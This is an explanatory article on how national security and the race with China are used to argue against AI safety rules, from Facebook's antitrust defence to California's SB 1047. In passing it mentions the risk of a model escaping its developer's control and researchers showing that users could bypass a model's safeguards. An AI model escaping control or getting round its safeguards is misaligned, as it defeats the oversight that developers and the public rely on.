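# National security arguments against AI safety regulation

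## What is the security argument against AI safety rules, and where did it come from?

In May 2025 Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the US Senate's commerce committee, announced a hearing on "Winning the AI Race". Cruz said the United States would beat China by out-innovating it and should not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) quotes the remark to show how American policymakers use rivalry with China to argue for light regulation at home.

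Cruz was making a security argument, the claim that a government should reject, weaken or delay a safety rule because the rule would harm national security. A safety rule is a legal duty on AI developers meant to prevent serious harm. It might require a company to test a model before release, report dangerous incidents, submit to an outside audit or get a regulator's approval. Legislators usually aim such rules at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Opponents of these rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have made versions of Cruz's argument.

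### Four forms of the argument

The most common version is the race argument, which holds that safety rules slow a country's developers and let a rival get ahead, gaining military and political advantages that it may never give up. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an essay against AI safety regulation in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen says the greatest risk of AI is that China "wins global dominance" and the West does not.

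Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds three assumptions in it. The first is that moving faster produces a durable lead, measured as the number of months by which one country's best models are ahead of another's. The second is that the rules significantly delay the developers who follow them. The third is that the net effect on security favours speed, counting both the speed lost and the dangers avoided. Abiri rejects all three, but the list is useful even to readers who disagree, because the race argument depends on every one of them. The argument is weak if a law delays developers by only two days, even if the lead is valuable, or if the rival copies each advance within eight weeks, even if dropping the law saves six months.

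Military officials argue more narrowly that the armed forces need the best AI quickly and without restrictions. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered the integration of AI into a variety of military systems, arguing that "speed wins". Lawfare reports that he also called moving too slowly a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning an imperfect match between what an AI system does and what people want from it. Hegseth was speaking about the military's own conduct, which safety rules for civilian developers do not directly govern. His argument applies to those rules only because the military buys much of its AI from these developers, so a duty on them may delay or limit what it receives.

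OpenAI and Google have used national security to argue against state AI laws. When the White House asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan in early 2025, OpenAI warned that state laws could hinder competitiveness and "undermine" national security, as quoted by Abiri. Google asked for preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, and said this would allow a single framework "focused on protecting national security". One can hold this view and still favour strict safety rules, provided that Congress writes them. But if Congress has written none, preemption removes the state laws without replacing them, and the argument becomes one against safety rules as such.

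In Europe and in middle-sized powers, the worry is often that rules will hold back domestic developers and leave hospitals, ministries and armies dependent on models that foreign companies control and foreign governments can cut off. The supplier may well be from an allied country. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks's review of 62 academic publications along with major policy documents, describes an EU that has adopted "a global AI race logic" and stresses digital sovereignty, and a presidential adviser in South Korea who promotes "sovereign AI" to countries wary of both American and Chinese dominance. Sovereignty can also justify regulation, since a government that cannot set terms for foreign suppliers has little sovereignty over them.

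All four claims differ from the purely economic claim that rules reduce growth. Vice President JD Vance made both kinds of claim at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry", which is an economic claim, and also that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their armies and intelligence services, which is a security claim. Economic and security claims need different evidence. If a rule cut every country's AI revenue by a tenth, it would hurt growth but leave the balance of power roughly where it was. A rule that cost almost nothing could still damage security if it forced a developer to publish instructions for attacking a power grid.

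Speakers often combine economic and national security arguments, and which one they choose seems to depend on the audience. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion article critical of the industry, notes that opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill to require safety testing, widely used economic arguments, while national security arguments appear to be especially effective at the national level.

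### Securitisation, and why a useful argument may be true

In international relations, securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures replace ordinary political debate. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security* (1998). Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that someone with authority, such as a minister, first makes a "securitising move" by declaring that something of value, often the state, faces destruction. Securitisation succeeds only when the relevant audience, which may be the public or a political or military elite, accepts both the claim and measures that the normal rules would not allow. For example, governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights, although road accidents kill many more people each year.

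The theory predicts that in a debate over AI rules, legislators would stop asking what a testing duty costs and what it prevents, and would ask whether having one would endanger the country. Evidence about compliance costs would lose its force, and supporters of the rule would have to defend their patriotism before they reached the details. Abiri describes something close to this when he writes that policy choices with several legitimate answers turn into "binary questions of national survival". The theory doesn't settle whether audiences accept this framing, which has to be checked case by case. It also fits AI rules imperfectly, because in the standard examples a government takes special powers to meet an emergency, whereas opponents of safety rules mostly want the government to hold back.

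Supporters of safety rules also frame AI as a security issue. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, a comparison of American, European and Chinese security language about AI, treats warnings of existential and systemic risk as securitising moves that win political attention and regulatory resources. A senator who fears that unregulated AI could kill everyone is asking colleagues to treat the vote as a matter of survival, as is one who fears that regulation will let China dominate the world.

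Showing that a security claim fits the theory of Buzan and his colleagues does not refute it. The theory explains how an issue comes to be treated as a threat in politics, not how dangerous it is. A paper by He and Heeks lists several reasons why treating AI as a security issue might be justified: most AI has both civilian and military uses, software is harder than missiles to contain within borders, and states and defence contractors already invest heavily in military applications.

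The same caution applies to motive. A company that profits from a security warning may still be right, but its interest makes its testimony weaker evidence. If it would give the warning whether or not the threat was real, the warning tells a listener very, little, and the listener has to examine the threat directly. Sincerity doesn't settle the matter either, since people sincerely believe false things. Transformer, whose main funder also gives money to reduce catastrophic risks, is highly critical of the race narrative but grants that some of its advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Abiri is less generous, writing that the Regulation Sacrifice persists because it serves powerful interests, "not because it serves security". A list of beneficiaries can support his claim about interests, but his claim about security needs evidence about leads, the harm done by delay and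 net security effects.

### China's plan and Facebook's notes, 2017 to 2019

In 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. People in American technology and defence took notice at once, according to Transformer. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. Vladimir Putin said the same year that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and the Trump administration's National Security Strategy called China a "strategic competitor".

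Some early talk of an AI race with China was meant to raise money and had nothing to do with regulation. Transformer recounts a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) One official later concluded that the story was just "a sales pitch".

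Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) saw risks in this rhetoric almost as soon as it began. Their paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, written in November 2017, separated the risks of an actual race from the risks of the race narrative. They worried that developers and governments would cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict would become more likely. They wrote that the rhetoric reflected "real shifts in strategy", including China's announcement of its ambitions, but they wanted the rush to develop AI framed in a way that would encourage collaboration.

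If they are right, the race argument can help make itself true, because a rival that constantly hears about a race may start racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) repeats the warning that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to once the narrative takes hold. It also quotes a later, harsher judgement by Ó hÉigeartaigh that US-associated actors have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. But China announced its goal of AI leadership in 2017, before American talk of a race became common, so that talk cannot explain the goal, though it may explain some of what China did afterwards.

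A well-documented early use of competition with China as an argument against regulation came on 10 April 2018, when Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, appeared before the US Senate. Cambridge Analytica, a research firm that had worked for the Trump campaign, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked which changes in the law would help and which would not. According to the Senate record, Zuckerberg named three things worth considering: simple explanations of how companies use data, users' control over what they share, and room for innovation. He said companies should obtain special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but that Americans must still be able to innovate in those areas "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

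Later accounts have overstated the remark. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, wrote in 2023 that Zuckerberg had presented consent requirements themselves as the risk. The transcript shows that he endorsed special consent in the same sentence as the remark and asked for a balance.

Zuckerberg's written notes were blunter. An Associated Press photographer photographed a page with a prepared answer on whether the government should break up Facebook. The answer was that American technology companies were a "key asset for America" and that "break up strengthens Chinese companies", according to Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018). The page is good evidence that Facebook had the China argument ready as a reply to a regulatory threat, but it is not evidence that Zuckerberg disbelieved it.

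Quartz's *Zuckerberg’s talking points* observed that China already had three billion-dollar companies devoted to face recognition while the United States had none, but attributed the gap largely to the Chinese state's support for the technology and use of it for surveillance. On that account, tightening or loosening American consent law would have made little difference to the gap.

By the autumn of 2018 *Wired* was writing of an "AI cold war", and He and Heeks trace the phrase's spread from that magazine's article. Some in the defence world were sceptical too. *Killer Apps* (2019), published by the Washington defence think tank CNAS, called the arms-race story "a mistaken view of the risks from AI" and warned that the story was creating new risks.

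### The fight over antitrust, 2019 to 2022

Facebook's prepared answer soon became an industry position. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then the company's chief operating officer, said people who worried about the power of American technology companies should also think of Chinese companies, which "are not going to be broken up". In 2021 members of Congress introduced a group of bills to curb the largest platforms. That September the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, replied with a white paper arguing that the bills posed dangers to national security.

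AI Now summarises its objections bill by bill. The ACCESS Act would compel platforms to share data and connect their services with other organisations, including foreign ones. The Platform Competition and Opportunity Act would restrict mergers and acquisitions by American companies but not by their foreign rivals, and the objection to the Ending Platform Monopolies Act was similar. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would weaken the companies' ability to resist malicious activity. Twelve former senior security officials made a similar argument in a letter that month. *Politico* found that all of them had ties to organisations linked to or funded by large technology companies.

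These objections vary in quality. The data-sharing objection concerns a particular provision and a way it could do damage, and a drafter could meet it by excluding foreign firms or adding a security exception. The association also complained of "undermining U.S. tech leadership", but that complaint applies to almost any law that burdens large American companies, so it gives a drafter nothing to amend.

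President Biden had already rejected the general argument in a July 2021 executive order, saying that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home and abroad, not tolerance of domestic monopolies. China was meanwhile tightening antitrust enforcement against its own champions, Alibaba and Tencent. It fined the companies but did not break them up, so Sandberg's narrow statement was still true, but the suggestion that Chinese companies escaped comparable scrutiny was wrong.

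None of the four bills became law. Their opponents also made many other arguments, so the bills' failure does not show how persuasive the security argument was.

A dispute over privacy brought AI itself into the argument. In September 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce objected that a proposed federal privacy law could hold American companies back when the country was "in a global race with China to lead the world in AI". AI Now replied that China already had a growing body of data-protection law, whatever the quality of its enforcement, and that the United States was the outlier in having no federal protections. Opponents of the privacy law were now defending the speed of AI development, as opponents of safety rules later would, rather than the size of Facebook or Google.

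### The National Security Commission on AI

The race idea also gained official standing through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up under Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google with investments in the field. In their 2021 final report, the commissioners wrote that unless the United States acted, it would "likely lose its leadership position in AI to China" within a decade. They recommended more federal money for research, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers. They also wanted tighter export controls on equipment for making semiconductors. Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips and related technology abroad.

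These are proposals for more government, and none is an attack on safety rules. AI Now points out that the commissioners even described the concentration of the AI industry in a few companies as a "threat" to American competitiveness. This put them at odds with the trade association on antitrust.

Later opponents of regulation could draw on the report's argument that delay is itself dangerous. The commissioners complained that the government worked "at human speed, not machine speed". They warned that delay in adopting AI would "push all of the risk onto the next generation of Americans", who would face a modern enemy with outdated tools. On this view, anyone who asks for more testing has to show that it is worth the delay. The commissioners were writing about how slowly government departments adopt new technology, so their reasoning applies to laws on private developers only if those laws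 cause a comparable delay.

Others soon made the connection. The Commission closed on 1 October 2021, and that month its leaders founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a privately funded organisation with the same stated goals. In a September 2022 report, the Project contrasted the United States with the European Union, which was then debating its AI legislation, and favoured "non-regulatory approaches to governance" of AI. AI Now complained that the Project never explained what those approaches were.

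In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad export controls on advanced chips bound for China. Within two months, the same rivalry had served as a reason both against regulating AI developers and for regulating the companies that sell them chips. Even if the United States is in a race, each law has to be assessed separately to see whether its restrictions help or hurt the country.

### From antitrust to AI safety

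When legislators turned their attention to frontier models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, opponents of regulation already had most of their case. Sandberg had drawn a comparison with Chinese companies that nobody would break up, and opponents now drew one with Chinese laboratories that supposedly faced no safety duties. They also kept the Commission's deadline and the habit, which AI Now had noted, of treating AI systems and the companies that make them as "strategic national assets". Andreessen has described the effect in private conversation. He says that policymakers who start out in favour of regulating AI change their position when he brings up China, and begin to say that American companies must succeed. He is an interested party describing his own persuasiveness, so his account is better evidence of what lobbyists believe works than of what actually persuades policymakers.

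The older argument did not fit AI safety rules exactly. The race argument against those rules depends on how many months a law would set the country back and how many months ahead the country is. Opponents of breaking up Facebook needed neither estimate to argue that large companies were good for national security.

In the antitrust fight, security arguments came mostly from opponents of the platform bills. The sponsors wanted more competition, so a legislator who ranked national defence above competition could vote against the bills in good conscience. Sponsors of AI safety rules often have security reasons of their own, such as stopping a model from helping someone build a biological weapon or from escaping its developer's control. A legislator who puts national security first therefore still has to decide whether the rule or the risk it addresses is the greater danger.

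## What is the strongest case that safety rules endanger national security?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", argued on television in June 2026 that the United States could lose the AI race to China if Washington created "an FDA for AI", because the US was only six to nine months ahead and "every month counts". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug may go on sale, and Sacks was objecting to an agency with similar power over AI models. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* reports that President Trump had signed a much milder order the week before, under which companies voluntarily share certain advanced models with the government before wider release.

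Sacks described Mythos, an AI model made by Anthropic, as being "at the level of a cyber weapon", and he said the government should act if evidence showed a real problem. But he complained that people were demanding intervention in something like a "moral panic", with very little evidence of the catastrophe they feared.

### What losing would mean

Marc Andreessen had described a Chinese victory three years earlier, in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party would spread its AI wherever China runs 5G networks, lends money for infrastructure or offers popular apps such as TikTok, and that those apps would become front ends for an AI under central control. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he wanted large companies and startups to build as aggressively as they could without government interference, and open-source developers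 to spread their models freely. He also warned that large companies might use false claims about AI risk to establish a government-protected cartel. If so, a licensing rule would hurt the West by slowing the companies it covers and shielding them from competitors that might have moved faster.

The danger Andreessen describes grows gradually, as one country after another adopts Chinese technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an AI investment fund, expects a more sudden one. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that China could still build it first.

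Aschenbrenner argues that AGI will speed up AI research once it can do the work of AI researchers. *Summary of Situational Awareness* gives his forecast that vastly superhuman systems will follow about a year later. Those systems would then speed up the rest of science and technology, including weapons, so that a century of discoveries might take a decade. A country that starts this process a few months late could soon face weapons it cannot match. AI Law Wiki's *Situational Awareness* cites his claim that a lead of even months could be overwhelming. He fears that if China built such systems first, it might establish a lasting totalitarian order.

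American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper from a Washington consultancy, argues that regulation could lead to an American defeat. Data centres, power lines and chip factories already take too long and cost too much to build in the United States, and AI laws would add to the delay and expense. Companies that had to keep rebuilding their compliance systems would stop making long-term plans, and investment would shrink. Chinese companies, which the paper describes as very lightly regulated and heavily subsidised, would then take foreign markets with cheaper products of similar quality. American intelligence agencies also rely on customised versions of commercial models, so rules that weakened those models could leave "dangerous blind spots" in the agencies' ability to detect threats.

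Rules may also bind one side more than the other. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that American courts would enforce an AI treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese developers ignored it. China is behind in the most capable models and in the hardware to run them, so it would gain from any arrangement that slowed everyone else while it sped up. The imbalance is greater with a domestic American safety rule, which doesn't bind laboratories in China even on paper.

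### Amodei's fear of China and his support for rules

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large-scale biological attack. He also explained why anyone who believed this would build the technology. One of his reasons, in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), was that "relinquishing this technology in the United States" would hand its power and risks to adversaries "who do not share our values".

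Abiri describes Amodei's statement as a warning against "pausing" American AI development, and says that its framing encourages acceleration rather than regulation. But Amodei spoke of relinquishing AI, which is more drastic than a pause that may last only months. A requirement to test models before release is milder than either.

In the rest of his testimony, Amodei argued for regulation. He asked Congress to consider making safety tests mandatory for all new models and barring the release of any that failed. He acknowledged a real possibility that such standards would cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and said this "may be a necessary outcome". To protect the American lead in the meantime, he wanted the government to keep chipmaking equipment, advanced chips and trained models from adversaries. He said this would give the country "enough breathing room to impose rigorous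 standards on our own companies".

Amodei was treating the lead as time that a country can partly use for safety. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he worried that if the United States and China were nearly level, nothing would hold either back, because AI has so much economic and military value. Aschenbrenner seems to share the concern. A reading list from Aalborg University includes a section of his essay headed "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety". A country with a two-year lead can stop to investigate an alarming test result, but it may feel unable to if its lead is only two weeks.

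Amodei went further in June 2026. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that outside experts test the most powerful models and that the government be able to block a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities without giving up the American lead. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), whose article *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* objects to letting the industry police itself. In November, Amodei still rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because, he says, authoritarian states must not build AI first. The essay then sets out principles for binding legislation, including limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

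Sacks and Amodei both fear a Chinese lead in AI. Sacks thinks an approval agency could cause one, but Amodei has proposed giving the government much the same power. Since people who share this fear can disagree about a rule, the argument against the rule needs further premises.

### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the race argument against a particular safety rule goes like this:

1. The United States and China are competing to build the most capable AI, and the United States is ahead by a matter of months.
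2. Falling behind would do the United States grave and perhaps lasting military and political harm.
3. The rule would take development time from American developers, and little or none from Chinese ones.
4. The lost time would make falling behind appreciably more likely.
5. This added danger is greater than the danger the rule would remove.
6. The government should therefore reject, weaken or delay the rule.

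The argument rests on the three premises that Abiri identifies, about lost time, the lead and the net effect on security. He calls the premise about time the "Low Drag Assumption", which is confusing because the premise is that rules cause a lot of drag. Abiri is a critic of the argument, so a defender would want to reword each premise.

Abiri reports three reasons opponents give for thinking that regulation slows AI development. Compliance takes money away from research, which can put a startup out of business. Reviews may last for months in a field where models quickly become obsolete. Researchers and investors may also move to countries with lighter rules. A defender would add that the difference between the American and Chinese delays is what matters. If each country's rules delay its own developers by three months, the gap between them stays the same.

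If a safety rule delays American developers, its effect on their lead over China depends on how Chinese laboratories make progress. Suppose the lead is eight months and the rule causes a three-month delay. If Chinese laboratories advance independently, the lead falls to five months. If they advance mainly by copying American models after release, they slow down too, and the lead may stay close to eight months.

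The effect also depends on whether the rule delays release or training. A company that must test each finished model for three months will always release three months late, but the delay need not grow as long as work on the next model continues during the tests. A rule that stopped training for three months in every generation would use up an eight-month lead by the third generation.

According to Abiri, his opponents promise to regulate AI once they have secured an "unassailable" lead. He says they expect that lead to last because data centres are expensive, export controls keep advanced chips from China, and customers find it costly to switch platforms. He argues that leads in AI disappear within months. Sacks also thinks the lead is short, but he sees that as a reason to hurry, while Abiri sees it as a reason not to give up safety for speed.

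Their disagreement depends on whether a lead of a few months could at some point be decisive. Aschenbrenner believes it could, so for him the lead only has to last until superintelligence arrives. If military uses of AI appear gradually and spread quickly, a three-month delay may put a country at a disadvantage for only about three months. A defender of this case can also give up the goal of dominance and argue only that the United States must not fall behind.

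Abiri's version of the security claim is the least fair to the other side. He attributes to his opponents the belief that every month of extra speed is worth more than "any risk reduction" that oversight could achieve. But Sacks said he was open to evidence of a problem, and the American Global Strategies paper grants that regulation will be important. Manning (2025), in *AI Arms Race 01*, a newsletter from the American Security Project, warns that the United States "could certainly regulate ourselves out of" dominance in AI, but also denies that regulation is unnecessary. Their arguments require only the more modest claim that a particular rule would do security more harm than good.

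They would also compare the rule with what would happen without it. Companies already test their own models, and some would share them with the government under Trump's voluntary scheme, so the only benefit of a legal duty to test would be catching dangers that these measures miss.

Defenders have two reasons for thinking that speed itself makes a country safer. One, which Abiri traces to the political scientist A. F. K. Organski, is that a large imbalance of power favours peace, because the stronger side has no need to fight and the weaker side would be foolish to try. The other concerns accidents. Manning says Chinese companies lag far behind American ones in AI safety. If so, a safety rule that let China take the lead could leave the world's most powerful systems with less careful developers, and so increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

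With these repairs the argument is harder to refute, but its defenders have to make it again for each rule.

### Two ideas of winning

People who want the United States to win the AI race mean different things by winning. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) describes two ways to win, reaching superintelligence first or owning the technology on which everyone else builds, and argues that Amodei's September plan threatened both.

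Aschenbrenner and Amodei are mainly concerned with being first. They think foreign sales matter much less than what the best laboratories can do. In his June essay, Amodei rejects treating AI as an instrument of trade policy and compares it to nuclear weapons. He writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. People who hold this view want to deny China advanced chips and stop it from stealing finished models. Anthropic made a similar case in May 2026, crediting the American lead in computing power partly to export controls.

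The American Global Strategies paper calls the race "a marathon, not a sprint" and gives global adoption equal weight with innovation. Its goal is for governments and companies around the world to choose American chips, cloud services and models over Chinese ones, which means competing on price and quantity as well as performance. The paper therefore urges caution about export controls and suggests that those on general-purpose AI technology "may already have outlived their usefulness". It also predicts that the eventual winner will have a significant presence in the Chinese market.

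By this measure, the United States may already be behind in one important area, open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Leavy says that China leads in these models and that people downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. Andreessen's venture capital firm, a16z (2026), complains that American policy restricted innovation while Chinese developers took over open-source AI. It fears that the values built into Chinese models will shape the answers people get on billions of devices about subjects such as Tiananmen Square.

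The two goals can require opposite policies. Selling advanced chips to a Chinese company spreads American technology but also helps a rival train better models. Publishing a powerful American model may win over developers in Brazil or Indonesia while giving Chinese laboratories a free copy.

The effects of safety rules differ in the same way. A three-month test before release may hardly change who reaches superintelligence first, if training continues during the test, but a foreign ministry that needs a model this month may buy a Chinese one. A limit on using AI to improve AI would slow progress towards superintelligence but leave today's products on sale. Leavy points out that open-weight models conflict with any rule that requires developers to be able to withdraw their models, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Such a rule would seriously harm a strategy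 of widest use, but it might help a strategy of being first, because it could keep the best models out of Chinese hands.

### Which rules are most exposed to the argument?

The argument is strongest against a requirement for government approval before release, because the agency controls how long the developer waits. Abiri argues that good procedures can make regulators faster, citing the FDA's median review time for new drugs, which fell from 26.6 months before Congress reformed the process in 1992 to about 9.9 months. But that is still longer than the lead Sacks described, so an AI agency that took as long could keep an American model off the market until China had its equal.

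An approval agency might also set a standard that nobody can meet. Dodge and Hochberg point to a letter the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic in June 2026, demanding in vague terms that the company treat its newest models as subject to export controls. Anthropic withdrew the models from public release. The letter was supposedly a response to Amazon researchers who had shown that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Dodge and Hochberg say no leading language model could pass such a test. The demand was an export control, not a safety rule, but a licensing agency could make the same mistake. The argument is weaker against a law that sets a deadline for the agency, states the standard in advance and covers only a few grave dangers.

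Similarly, if a law makes developers pay for any harm their models contribute to, without saying what precautions are enough, a company cannot estimate the cost of a release and may hold back a useful model. The problem is worst for open-weight developers, who could face claims over versions that strangers have altered. Abiri himself writes that uncertain liability "creates paralysis", though he concludes that governments should write clear rules.

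Differing state laws can be costly even when each is reasonable. Fifty states might each define a dangerous model differently and set different tests and deadlines, so a developer would have to repeat much of the same work without making anyone safer. Sacks wants Congress to set "one rulebook". This objection no longer applies if the states copy one another's laws.

The argument is weakest against rules that require transparency and incident reports, because companies can keep training and releasing models while they comply. Amodei says that Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois because nobody yet knew which stricter requirements would be useful. He warned that if legislators fixed a list of requirements too early, the least important ones could take up 95% of a company's compliance effort. Published documents could still help attackers or reveal valuable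 research, but the law can let companies give those details to the government confidentially.

Some safety rules protect America's lead even though they take time to follow. In 2023 Amodei asked for strict cybersecurity standards for companies that store powerful models, and Aschenbrenner holds that American safety work will be mostly irrelevant if another country steals the finished system. Better locks and background checks might delay a laboratory by several weeks, but a theft could give China the results of years of American work. Anyone who opposes safety rules out of fear of China therefore has good reason to support security requirements.

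## How has the argument been used against AI laws in the American states?

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024, would have required AI developers to protect their largest models from unauthorised access and test them for dangerous abilities. Legislators worried about China had reason to support at least the first duty. But opponents cited China against the bill as a whole, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

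### What SB 1047 required

The bill applied to models that took more than $100 million and more than 10^26 computing operations to train, a scale that no known model had then reached. It also covered versions of those models that someone had spent more than $10 million fine-tuning, or training further for a particular purpose. Wiener wanted to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

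*All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) describes the final version of the bill, which would have required developers to write a safety plan, publish it with sensitive passages removed, and review it every year. Before using or releasing a model, they would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent one. They would also have had to be able to shut down the models they controlled, report safety incidents, and hire an outside auditor each year. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were, and employees who reported dangers would have gained legal protection.

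SB 1047 would not have required developers to get an agency's permission before releasing a model, so it was much less vulnerable to the race argument than the "FDA for AI" that Sacks later opposed. It was most vulnerable on liability, which was uncertain because California's attorney general could have sued a developer for failing to take reasonable care.

Wiener narrowed SB 1047 in mid-August, partly at Anthropic's request. According to GovTech's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, he dropped a planned new agency and the threat of perjury charges over safety statements, and allowed the attorney general to sue only if harm had occurred or was imminent. He also replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with the weaker duty of reasonable care. Anthropic then gave the bill measured support. The Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by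 30 to 9. Some of the best-known attacks on the bill were made before these changes and refer to a stricter version.

### China in the campaign against the bill

Andreessen's venture capital firm, a16z, ran the most intense campaign. In June 2024 Anjney Midha, one of its partners, argued in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* that America's adversaries were not slowing down, and that the bill was therefore "almost an asymmetric warfare against ourselves" (Midha, 2024). He thought it highly unlikely that models would go rogue and produce weapons of mass destruction, and wanted the government to invest in AI to defend against attackers who misuse it. By July the campaign had grown to include letters, podcasts, social media posts and a website. Wiener (2024) responded to it in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*.

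The firm's legal chief replied to Wiener in a letter on 2 August. a16z (2024) wrote that Chinese companies in particular were "rapidly catching up to the most advanced American AI models", and that because AI mattered to the country's growth and security, this was "the worst time" to introduce "unproven and arbitrary burdens". That passage takes up two sentences of the fourteen-page letter. Most of the rest concerns startups, vague definitions, criminal penalties and the constitutional limits on a state's power over interstate commerce.

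Two trade associations, SIIA for software companies and CTA for consumer electronics companies, told Governor Newsom in the first paragraph of their *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would "weaken U.S. national security". They never mentioned the armed forces, the intelligence agencies or China. They came closest to explaining how the bill would do this when they predicted that it would restrict the development of safety tools and direct users to "less safe foreign models". A separate coalition letter, published by the R Street Institute, warned of damage to "America's global leadership in AI".

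Many opponents did not mention security. Eight groups, including NetChoice (2024), argued that California would bear real costs to prevent theoretical harms, and cited Europe as a warning. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to lost growth and duplicated federal work, though two years earlier it had cited a global race with China in opposing a federal privacy bill. An *Open Letter* with 228 signatures asked for a veto to protect open-source development and small businesses. China appears only in comments that signers added, such as one from a startup president who asked Newsom, "Who would you rather win, China or America?"

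The opponents who did cite a foreign rival had to explain how one state's law would harm the whole country. Their most common prediction, that developers would leave California, doesn't explain this, because if a laboratory moves from San Francisco to Austin, California loses jobs and tax revenue but the American lead doesn't change. The a16z letter mentions losing developers to other countries, "including China", but its examples are companies such as Apple and Tesla expanding in North Carolina and Texas.

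Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 also disagreed about whether companies could avoid the bill by leaving California. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply from Encode Justice, the youth group that co-sponsored the bill, Gandhi wrote that moving headquarters would not help, because the bill would apply to anyone doing business in the state. In its letter, a16z answered that courts presume state laws stop at the state's borders, so leaving would work. If a16z was right, the bill could hardly have affected the race with China, because American developers could have carried on elsewhere in the United States. The race argument is stronger if Gandhi was right, because the bill would then have bound almost every leading American laboratory, but the threat to leave would have been mostly empty.

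Even if a law binds the leading laboratories, the national security argument holds only if the law also slows them down. Neither a16z nor the trade associations estimated how many months SB 1047 would delay a model. Wiener said the bill asked companies to formalise safety tests they had already promised to carry out (Senator Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024). If they were keeping those promises, the testing itself would have taken little extra time, and most of the new burden would have come from audits, paperwork and fear of lawsuits. By the same reasoning, much of the bill's benefit would have come from holding companies to promises they were breaking or would have broken later.

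The opponents' best evidence of a growing burden concerned the size thresholds. According to a16z, at least three existing models already exceeded the bill's computing threshold for fine-tuned models, and none had sixteen months earlier. The computing power used for training was growing about fourfold each year. The firm compared the bill to export controls from the 1990s that restricted "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone. Journalist Garrison Lovely replied in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024) that a startup that could spend $100 million training a model could afford basic safety practices. Lovely's argument is more convincing for the bill's first years. But a fixed computing threshold would have needed regular revision, and the bill did give a state agency the job of updating it.

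Some of a16z's other claims were wrong. Midha said that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes. Lovely points out in *Lies and deception* that the bill's text at the time stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The error matters to the race argument because an impossible standard would stop American development, while a duty to take reasonable precautions would only make it more expensive.

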